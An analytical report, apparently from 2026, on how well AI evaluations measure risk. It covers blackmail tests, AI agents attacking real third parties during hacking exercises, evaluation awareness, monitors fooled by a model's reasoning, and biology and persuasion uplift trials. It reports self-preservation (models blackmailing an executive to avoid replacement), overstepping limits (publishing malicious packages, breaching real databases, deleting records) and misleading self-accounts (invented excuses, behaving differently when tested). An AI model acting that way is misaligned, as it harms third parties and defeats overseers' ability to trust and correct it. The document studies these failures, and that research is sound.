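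The harness can have a similarly large effect, so a headline score is hard to interpret without knowing which harness was used. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar, game-like environments whose rules the player has to work out. On a single day in September 2026, its publisher, the ARC Prize Foundation, released two scores for GPT-6 Astra. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's working memory. The lower score is better for comparing models from different companies because they are all tested with the same harness. The higher score is closer to what a customer might get from a product that includes those features.

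### Blackmail in a fictional company

Tests of propensity pose a further difficulty, because testers have to create a situation in which a model might misbehave. The best-known examples are Anthropic's blackmail scenarios from 2025. A test of Claude Opus 4 caused alarm that May, and Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025) then extended it to 16 models from several developers.

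The researchers gave each model a harmless-sounding goal, such as promoting American competitiveness, and control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace the model with a system that had a different goal. The model could send messages without approval, and nobody asked it to threaten anyone.

In 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed an executive 96% of the time, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 79%. OpenAI's o3 often misunderstood the scenario, so the researchers adapted it, and o3 then blackmailed the executive in 9% of runs. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals, the models did not blackmail the executive.

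The exact interval for 96 cases in 100 is 90% to 99%, far narrower than any of those for The Last Ones, but it applies to only one script. The researchers acknowledged that they had left the models few options other than failure or harm, and had put the important facts unnaturally close together. They also knew of no such behaviour in real use.

The 96% is the rate of blackmail in one scripted situation, so it cannot be used alone to estimate how often blackmail would happen in the real world. The number of real cases also depends on how many tasks the model performs and what share of them present such a situation, and the experiment measured neither. In a billion tasks, a 96% rate would produce about 96 cases if one task in 10 million resembled the script, but probably none if one in 10 billion did.

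Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at AISI criticised research on AI "scheming" more broadly in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared it with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. Some of the ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes and read human meanings into the animals' signs. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, he found that many of its signs followed prompts from the trainers. Summerfield and colleagues see similar weaknesses in some scheming studies, including reliance on anecdotes, a lack of proper control conditions, vague theories, and language that attributes human motives to models.

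This criticism applies only partly to the blackmail study. The researchers ran each scenario many times and varied the conditions, so their main result is not an anecdote. The control runs suggest that the threat and the conflict over goals caused the behaviour. They do not show that a model "wants" to survive, because it could instead be continuing a familiar story in which a threatened machine fights back. The comparison with Nim fits because the researchers wrote the emails that prompted the behaviour.

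A contrived test like the study's can still prove that a behaviour is possible. If someone claims that ordinary safety training prevents models from blackmailing people without being told to, one genuine counterexample refutes the claim, however odd the circumstances. The victim of a real threat also wouldn't care whether the model was following a stock plot. But where else the model would misbehave depends partly on whether it was pursuing a goal or acting out a story. If it was acting out a story, the danger may be confined to situations that resemble one, whereas a model pursuing a goal could also misbehave in ordinary situations.

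The 2025 rates also no longer describe current models. Anthropic has since reported, in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), that Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, and its later models no longer resort to blackmail in this test. Training may have improved the models' behaviour generally, which would be good news. But a model can also do well because its developer trained it on situations too similar to the test, or because it recognises the test. A perfect score on a famous scenario therefore doesn't show that current models would behave well in an unfamiliar one.

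### Measured gaps between simulation and reality

Few studies have quantified the error that a simulation introduces. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) summarises one that did, an experiment by Seshadri and colleagues on AI agents that handle retail customer service requests. Testers usually have another language model play the customer. Seshadri and colleagues compared these simulated customers with real people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria.

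The agents' success rates shifted by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer, so a five-point lead of one agent over another could reflect the choice of simulated customer. The simulated customers were also more polite than real ones and asked more questions. Testing with them underestimated agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones, so subtracting a fixed amount from every score would not correct the error.

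Some tests have more basic faults. Caban cites a review of ten popular benchmarks for AI agents, which found flawed tasks in seven. In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Running such a simple agent through a test takes little effort, and a score means little without this check.

Caban argues that errors in the tasks, the simulation and the grading compound. If a test keeps 70% of the valid information at the first stage, 80% at the second and 75% at the third, it keeps at most 42% overall:

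0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42.

Caban presents this only as a rough model. He could not measure the loss from grading for any of the benchmarks he examined, so the 42% is an illustration, not an estimate for a real test. The model also assumes that each stage can only reduce validity, whereas the errors that Seshadri and colleagues found could raise or lower a score. The formula is useful mainly as a warning that a reliable grader cannot make up for a badly designed task.

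These figures do not apply to hacking, because a customer and a company network have little in common. AISI says its evidence does not show how models' abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems. To find out, testers would have to compare a model's results on a simulated network with its results on real networks whose owners had agreed to the attack.

Testers have begun to use real systems. In a two-week exercise, the AI Security Institute had several frontier models search a staging copy of its own research platform for faulty settings. The models found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that models can find weaknesses in a real design that nobody had planted, but the exercise didn't test whether they could carry out an attack while people tried to stop them.

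Irregular's *FrontierCyber* explains why testers still use artificial tasks. Irregular tests AI models, so it has an interest in promoting its method. Testers can repeat a test with a known solution and compare models on it, but such a test covers only the routes that someone has planted or documented. Searching for new flaws in public software is more realistic, but the results depend on the choice of software, the timing and luck, and testers cannot use a flaw as a fresh test once they have disclosed it. As a compromise, Irregular brings real software into a controlled environment and keeps the conditions of each run the same. This is less artificial than planting flaws, but a controlled copy still has no customers to disrupt and no staff who might notice the attack. Field data, such as the public records of software flaws that Mosk studied, include those real-world conditions but lack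 the control.

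## How models behave when they suspect a simulation

A simulated network also differs from a real one because the model may notice the simulation, which can skew a test result in either direction. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A test of conduct can understate the risk if the model recognises the test and behaves better than it would in use. Simulation awareness is a model's belief, right or wrong, that its surroundings are fake. If a model thinks its targets are fake, it may act more freely than it would in use, and the test then overstates the risk.

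### How large the errors can be

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of real tasks, but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in only 2% of their runs.

For simulation awareness, let s be the share of runs in which the model treats its surroundings as fake, m₁ its rate of misconduct in those runs, and m₀ its rate in the others. The overall rate is

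r = s·m₁ + (1 − s)·m₀.

As an illustration, a model might misbehave in 35% of the runs it treats as fake (m₁) and 2% of those it treats as real (m₀). In a test where it treats 90% of runs as fake, testers would see misconduct in about 32% of them all. In real work, where it might treat 1% of tasks as fake, the rate would be about 2%, so the test would overstate the risk more than tenfold.

That comparison assumes that the model calls its surroundings fake because they are fake. A model might also call them fake because this lets it carry on with a task. Then s could also be high on the real internet whenever the model gets stuck. If s were 70% in such cases, the real rate would be 25%, and the test would overstate it only slightly. Much of the argument over recent results is about which of these explanations is right.

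Testers usually check for test awareness by reading a model's chain of thought, the working notes it writes before it acts, but this misses some cases. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that tools for examining a model's internal activity indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing the suspicion down. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* adds that the suspicion was most common in scenarios about losing control of a model, such as resistance to shutdown. Tests may therefore understate risk the most for some of the most worrying behaviours.

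### AISI's July 2026 incident

In July 2026 AISI saw a model call its targets simulated when they were real. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters switched off. It had run one hacking exercise 122 times across several models. *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (Schneier, 2026) quotes AISI's account, in which agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in ten of those runs. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

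In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. In its reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas", as if AISI had invented them. The maintainer refused the code.

The Record quotes AISI as saying that its own design choices had enabled the behaviour "to some degree", so ten runs in 122 is not a reliable estimate of how often it would occur in ordinary use.

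### What happened when AISI edited the record

In November AISI published a study of why this had happened, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026). When a model has produced more text than it can hold in its working memory, it writes a summary of events and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and replaced wording that wrongly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was live.

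The researchers let the model resume the task from each edited summary, while another AI model generated the outside world's responses so that nobody could come to harm. Separately, from the same summaries, they asked the model direct questions, such as whether an attack would harm a real person. They ran the resumed task 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, or 225 times per model.

After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs (exact 95% interval 86% to 100%). When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

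Six of the seven models in the main comparison, all but Anthropic's Opus 5.5, often continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, this gap between answers and actions was clear in only three models, Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Every model began partway through an attack that Mythos 5 had started, so the experiment measures willingness to continue an attack, not the likelihood of starting one.

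Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons models gave for calling the maintainer simulated and identified 15 that they considered clearly invalid. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use one. In 12% of answers, it cited the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake world, although that was the actual year. Every invalid reason supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of them than less capable Anthropic models did, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning", probably aimed at finishing the task. However, they compiled the list from answers they had already seen, and 14 of the 15 reasons occurred in Mythos 5's answers, so the list may cover that model's invalid reasons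 better than those of other models.

### One hundred simulated scenarios

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, AISI ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Each scenario began with a hacking exercise in which every earlier attempt had failed. The researchers tracked how far the model went towards attacking a third party outside the exercise, from looking into a possible target to trying to deliver malicious code. They also recorded how often the model correctly stated in its reasoning that the results of its commands were fabricated.

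| Model | Runs | Reached the final stage | Called its results fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

For Mythos 5 and Opus 5, the last column comes from 100 extra runs. Some of the low rates are less reassuring than they look. Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more memory. GPT-5.5 never reached the final stage, but when it stopped, its reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, as did the reasoning of Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The other five models mostly cited harm or the limits of the exercise.

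Astra's result is the hardest to interpret because Astra usually identified the simulation. AISI had tried to prevent this. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the changes AISI made after earlier versions of the test. It gave the AI model that simulated the outside world tools for calculations the model had been getting wrong, told the model to watch for its usual mistakes, and gave it more chances to go back and correct any that Astra had spotted. Astra still called its results fabricated in 89% of runs in the November study.

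For the same reason, Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their main analysis of the edited summaries. That experiment depends on the model believing the added evidence. If Astra kept attacking after reading that the maintainer was real, it might have been ignoring the danger or have correctly concluded that no maintainer existed.

Unclear instructions explain part of Astra's behaviour. In the ten scenarios that had provoked it most in early testing, Astra reached the final stage in 26 of 50 runs. After Souly and colleagues added one sentence stating that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it did so in 4 of 49. Astra also asked for permission for a specific action in 82% of runs in these scenarios. The reply was always the same automated message to use its best judgement, which Astra treated as approval in 44% of runs.

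### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic, which built Mythos 5, had similar incidents. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that AISI had given its agents internet access on purpose, while Anthropic's tests had it because of a configuration error. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents, all in exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access.

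Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used a leaked password or key to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into another organisation's system and stopped when it recognised the name of a real company. Opus 4.7 found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target, downloaded its users' data and deleted records. An early version of Opus 4.6 broke its own target by accident and tried to abandon the task eight times, but a fault in the harness prevented it, and it then broke into a third party's system.

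Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. It also investigated the first three incidents by replaying them from chosen moments with altered evidence.

When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, Mythos 5 clearly acknowledged evidence that the systems were real after only 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of a simulation in 72% of cases and did not address the question in the rest. The model could evidently read the evidence correctly, but did not do so while pursuing the task.

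Stronger evidence that the target was real changed what Mythos 5 wrote more than what it did. In replays starting where it was about to commit to the malicious package, signs of a real system raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45%. It stopped taking the original route only when a line stated outright that the target was a live host on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

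This seems to conflict with AISI's experiment, in which none of the 16 clarifications stopped an attack. The timing may explain the difference. Anthropic's line appeared in the most recent output, whereas AISI's clarifications were in a summary of an attack already under way. Anthropic found that a reminder of the task's limits stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

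The other two models behaved differently. The research model always backed off when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that its surroundings were real. It backed off in only 5.5% of replays without that statement, so its restraint in the actual incident may have been luck. It also gave up readily when Anthropic offered it a permitted way to end the task. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as a real company, but assumed that the company had agreed to take part. A notice denying permission cut the share of replays in which it touched the real system from about 69% to 23%, and a direct prohibition cut it to zero. Opus 4.7's conduct therefore came from a careless assumption about permission, not from suspecting a simulation.

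### Safer models, or better recognition of the test

In AISI's 100 scenarios, Anthropic's newer models scored far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that the exercise was a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose in 45% of answers when asked afterwards. Better training and better recognition of the test would both lower the rate of misconduct, and AISI says it can't tell how much each contributed.

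Suppose a newer model wrote down no suspicion in 30 runs and behaved well in all of them. The exact 95% interval for its misconduct rate in such runs would be 0% to 12%, well below Mythos 5's 60%. This would suggest a real improvement if those 30 scenarios were otherwise like the rest and the model had written down every suspicion. Mythos Preview had suspicions it did not write down, which gives some reason to doubt the second condition.

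Anthropic's replays provide further evidence because they start from records of real incidents, which contain fewer of the mistakes that give a simulation away. At the decisive point in the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 held back on the next turn in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85% and Opus 5 in all of them. In the research model's incident, however, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5.1 did about 75% of the time. The results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5 cover single turns that follow another model's actions, so they are a limited guide to how either would behave from the start. They suggest that Mythos 5.1 has improved and that Opus 5 has improved less evenly.

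A real improvement also has a plausible cause. Anthropic had left some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, and now calls this a mistake. It later trained an experimental version of the model on a wider set of these exercises. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, that version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. These scores also come from simulated scenarios, so they don't rule out better recognition of the test.

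Anthropic's simulation of the hacking incidents found much higher rates of misconduct in the newer models than AISI's did. In 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. Mythos 5.1 did so 33% of the time and Opus 5 31%, compared with 0.3% and 1% in AISI's study. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and its simulator tried to provoke misconduct. Mythos 5 was by far the worst of the three in both studies, but neither study's rates would hold in other settings.

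In its system card, Anthropic rated Mythos 5's behaviour in pre-release tests as roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8. In AISI's later study, Opus 4.8 reached the final stage far less often than Mythos 5. Anthropic says it had never tried a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution.

### Reading a model's reasoning as evidence

Many of these findings rely on what models wrote about their own actions. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) separates evidence that an agent acted from evidence of why it acted. When it says a model "believed" something, it means only that the model's reasoning contained the statement. This rule is sensible because a model's account of itself can be incomplete or wrong, and can vary with how someone asks for it. When Anthropic described a question as a private note that its operators would not read,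 Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of answers, up from 13%.

The reason a model gives for its actions may also be an excuse. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes cited errors in the simulation that did not exist. It claimed, for example, that a 64-character code had only 63 characters and was therefore fake. Within a single run, it often called the same target real at one point and simulated at another. In the November study, its reasoning mentioned possible real-world harm in 99% of the runs in which it attacked.

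Such reasoning can mislead AI systems that monitor other models. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when it could see only the actions and their results.

Experiments that vary the evidence of a simulation and observe how the model behaves are more informative, because they do not depend on the model's honesty. They still require classifying thousands of transcripts, and both organisations used AI models for this. In AISI's November study, Opus 5 simulated the outside world, classified the results and was one of the models under test. Human checks reduce the risk of systematic error, but a classifier from a different developer would have been a useful comparison.

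### Whether misconduct in a "fake" setting should count

Anthropic at first largely believed what its models said. In July it described the three incidents it then knew of as closer to operational failures, because the models appeared to believe that the real targets they attacked were simulated. If so, the main remedy is a better-isolated test, and misconduct in an openly fake setting is weak evidence about behaviour in real use. In September Anthropic withdrew this interpretation and wrote that it should not have inferred what Claude believed from what Claude said. It remains cautious about its simulated tests, in which a model that calls its surroundings fake is correct.

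AISI recommends that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when the model says the setting is simulated, mainly because models also say this in real settings. Järviniemi and colleagues cite the incidents and OpenAI's finding of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic.

The OpenAI figure is weak support for this, because if a model calls its surroundings fake in most tests but in under 1% of real work, the statement is a fairly good sign that it is in a test. The incidents are stronger support, because they show how a model behaves when it is stuck on a hacking task. On the real internet, Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated after 72% of its actions. In terms of the formula above, s was high in the situation that the tests imitate, so there is little reason to discount Mythos 5's results on this ground. None of these studies includes a comparable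 real incident involving Astra, so its 32% could be far too high or roughly right.

AISI's position is also stronger on whether a model broke its instructions than on how often it would harm real people. A model that attacks a third party after reading which targets are in scope has broken its instructions, whether or not the third party exists, and testers can reasonably count that as a failure. How often the same model would harm real people depends on how often real users give it impossible tasks with vague limits, and on the safeguards that both organisations had switched off.

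## Controlled trials with human participants

A model can help someone make a biological weapon only if that person can use its advice. Many biology tests put expert-level questions directly to the model, without a human participant. METR (2026) notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That score measures the model's knowledge, but a beginner may not know what to ask, may not notice a wrong answer, and may lack the manual skill to follow a correct one.

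### How an uplift trial works

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had. To measure it, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, one with the model and the internet and the other with the internet alone. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so the model is the most likely cause of any large difference between them. The second group needs the internet because people can already learn a great deal from search engines and videos. Researchers also choose the main outcome in advance so they cannot later pick whichever result looks most striking.

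The usual measure is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and 2 means AI doubles the success rate.

### The largest laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. They attempted five tasks that model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless substitutes. Nobody taught them the methods. The AI group could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters switched off. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before the researchers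 assigned them to groups.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks. Staff graded the work without knowing which group it came from, and dropouts counted as failures. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though none of these differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. It became significant when Hong and colleagues counted only people who had attended nearly every session. But they tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, which raises the chance of at least one false positive from 5% to about 19% if the tests are independent.

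The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely involve the same people.

### What nine successes can show

Only nine people completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, each of the nine was about equally likely to come from either group, and the AI group would have four or fewer of them half the time. If AI doubled the success rate, each would have a two-in-three chance of coming from the AI group. The chance that this group would still have four or fewer is

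P(X ≤ 4) = Σ C(9, k) (2/3)ᵏ (1/3)⁹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.14, summing from k = 0 to 4.

If AI really doubled success, a trial like this would therefore produce a result this poor for AI about one time in seven. The exact split of four to five is about 2.4 times as likely if AI makes no difference as if it doubles success. A reader who had considered only those two possibilities, and thought them equally likely, should raise the probability of no difference from 50% to about 71%, a modest change for an eight-week trial.

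Hong and colleagues planned the trial expecting success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The rate they found was much lower, and they calculate that the trial therefore had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with a 90% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 350 people in each group, according to a standard sample-size formula.

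The trial is much more informative about large gains. The 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 percentage points in favour of the internet group to 6.9 in favour of the AI group. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* The forecasts were 12% without AI and 27% with it, a gain of 15 points. The trial's result is hard to reconcile with a gain that large, at least for beginners who have these models and eight weeks to work. With more time, more people in both groups might have finished, and a larger difference might have appeared.

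Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a Bayesian model, which combines the results with mild starting assumptions. They estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% chance of any benefit. They turned to this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had fixed in advance. The same model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.3 (0.69 to 2.35), so it would be a mistake to multiply 1.4 by itself for each core task and conclude that AI nearly triples success.

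### Tasks on paper and tasks at the bench

Developers run uplift studies too, but most published ones use written tasks and people with more training. OpenAI tested GPT-4 in 2024 with biologists and students, and Anthropic's system cards for Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview describe trials in which biologists with doctorates wrote laboratory protocols or attack plans. Outside the companies, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested beginners on questions and computer-based tasks from eight benchmarks.

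| Study | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | 50 biologists with doctorates, 50 students | Written | Accuracy up 0.88 points out of 10 for biologists and 0.25 for students, neither significant |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5 | Biologists with doctorates | Written | Score 1.97 times as high |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | 33 biologists with doctorates | Written | Average score 0.64, compared with 0.37 |
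| *LLM Novice Uplift* | 57 beginners | On a computer | 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87) |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 beginners | Laboratory | Completion 0.79 times as likely (interval 0.24 to 2.62) |

The rows measure different things, so the table can't be used to rank models. The results suggest that AI raises scores on written and computer-based tasks more clearly than it raises success in a laboratory.

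Part of the reason is that a written plan earns credit for each correct part, while an experiment can fail because of a single mistake. A plan that scores 0.64 does not have a 64% chance of working, and Anthropic's graders did not consider even the best plan fully workable. Manual skill also matters. Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show a technique that text can only describe.

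In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported an analysis by the research groups SecureBio and RAND of the participants' conversations with the models. The models had often given incorrect advice, so lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Hong and colleagues had seen a sign of this in one task, where the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was no more likely to request the right ones.

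Participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and even on the computer-based tasks, beginners with AI scored lower than the models did alone. But participants who used the models more did not do noticeably better at growing cells, which is some evidence that more use alone would not have helped.

The relevance of these studies to companies' safety thresholds depends partly on who takes part. Trials with doctorate-holders give only indirect evidence about Anthropic's biological-weapons threshold, which concerns people with a basic technical background, because an expert can catch errors that would defeat a beginner. The laboratory trial had the right kind of participant, but its tasks left out much of a real project, including obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues also note that experts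 have not agreed on how much uplift would be dangerous.

### A trial in which AI clearly won

Trials with people do not always make AI look less impressive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion, the last of which measured real donations. In that online experiment, participants chatted by text with either Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers, while a control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person. Each participant then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years.

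People who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the control group, and those who talked to canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The difference between the AI and the canvassers was 14.7 pence, with a 95% interval of 11.3 to 18.1, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The claim that AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been from 1.5 to 11.6 pence.

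This experiment could detect an effect much more easily than the laboratory trial could, because it had 2,888 participants and every one of them provided a usable measurement. The task also took place entirely in text. In the earlier experiments, which measured political opinions, the AI wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Writing quickly helps in an argument, but it does little for a beginner in the laboratory who is limited by manual skill.

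The AI replaced the canvassers rather than assisting them, so the experiment did not measure uplift in the strict sense. The stakes were also low, because participants were giving away up to £1 that the researchers had just given them. About four and a half months later, when the researchers offered a new bonus, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on what people gave. The experiment is strong evidence that AI can persuade people to give away small sums during a conversation, but much weaker evidence about elections or large frauds.

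### What the 2025 trial implies about newer models

Nobody appears to have published a randomised laboratory trial using models released in 2026. The trials with 2026 models cover persuasion and written plans. Any estimate of how much the newest models would help a beginner with laboratory work must therefore be extrapolated from the 2025 trial, and it may be wrong.

The trial's null result does not rule out risk from the models of late 2026, or even from the models it tested, since a doubling of success remains possible. Rodriguez and colleagues found 2026 models more accurate than those of mid-2025. If wrong advice held the participants back, better advice should help, though it would help less with poor technique. The trial also tested only beginners working alone. METR points out that a trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would be much harder to run.

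A higher benchmark score does not overturn the trial's result. Models already beat most virologists on troubleshooting questions before the trial began, yet beginners still gained no clear advantage in completing the core tasks. A higher score on similar questions therefore cannot show that the gap between knowledge and practice has closed. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, also published in November, introduces a more relevant benchmark of 100 tasks in interpreting raw experimental data, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. But the benchmark tests AI agents working on data and does not measure how beginners perform in the lab.

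The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is better evidence than a general benchmark because it concerns a specific fault that affected real participants. It is a good reason to expect more uplift from 2026 models than from 2025 models. The size of the increase depends on whether beginners can act on the better advice, which only another trial with people can measure.

### Why trials are slow and who pays for them

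The METR post, by a co-author of the laboratory trial, explains the delay. Developers usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. A team of four spent more than a year on the trial, and companies launched four new frontier models while it was running. The results appeared in February 2026, nearly eight months after the first session.

The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the $2.9 million that METR gives as the cost of LAB-Bench, a leading biology benchmark. The post therefore argues that skilled staff are scarcer than money. It proposes a trial about every six months, which AI companies could fund jointly or government institutes could run. The results would show how far to trust the quicker tests that developers run on each model. This would work only if developers can tighten a model's safeguards after release, which rules out models that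 anyone can download.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, paid for the laboratory trial with two philanthropic funders, Sentinel Bio and the Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication, so the industry had some say in whether the result appeared. It had less opportunity to influence the result itself, because the researchers had registered the main outcome in advance and graded the work blind. They lowered the pass mark for one task after the trial, but before they learned who had been in which group.

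The UK AI Security Institute funded the persuasion experiments and employs several of the researchers. Outsiders can rerun the statistical analysis using public data, but the institute's rules keep most of the conversations private.

Nobody seems to have measured whether null results get as much publicity as alarming ones. The laboratory result reached specialists, and METR reports that it led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The team behind the trial also publicised it in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, which gives the null result before mentioning a "positive trend". A null result from a developer's own trial could more easily go unreported. If developers registered every uplift trial before it began, outsiders could at least count those whose results were never reported.

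## What happened outside the laboratory after the warnings

Anthropic's April 2026 claims about Mythos Preview can be checked against events outside the laboratory as well as against trials whose conditions researchers choose. If the model had found thousands of serious flaws, software maintainers would confirm and repair many of them, and much of that work leaves a public record. Seven months of such records now exist, and people have drawn opposite conclusions from them.

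### Anthropic's count from May to November

By 22 May Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and listed 23,019 candidate flaws. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of them as high or critical in severity. Six security firms engaged by Anthropic, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had checked 1,752 of these. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws, but only 62.4% to be real and of high or critical severity.

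The lower figure is the better test of Anthropic's April estimate, which the company had extrapolated from only 198 reports. In the larger sample, more than a third of the findings the model rated serious were minor or not real. The larger sample still supported the claim of "thousands", because 62.4% of 6,202 is nearly 3,900.

On 2 November Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard. The firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% of those to be real. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to maintainers, who had patched 629 of the flaws. Roughly 28,000 candidates had gone neither to the firms nor to a maintainer, so the total is a count of possible flaws that need checking. It also includes findings by Claude models other than Mythos Preview.

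The 94.2% includes duplicates and "won't fix" findings, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). "Won't fix" findings are real bugs that maintainers are unlikely to repair, for example because the faulty code is rarely reached. Anthropic also prioritises the findings that look most serious, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

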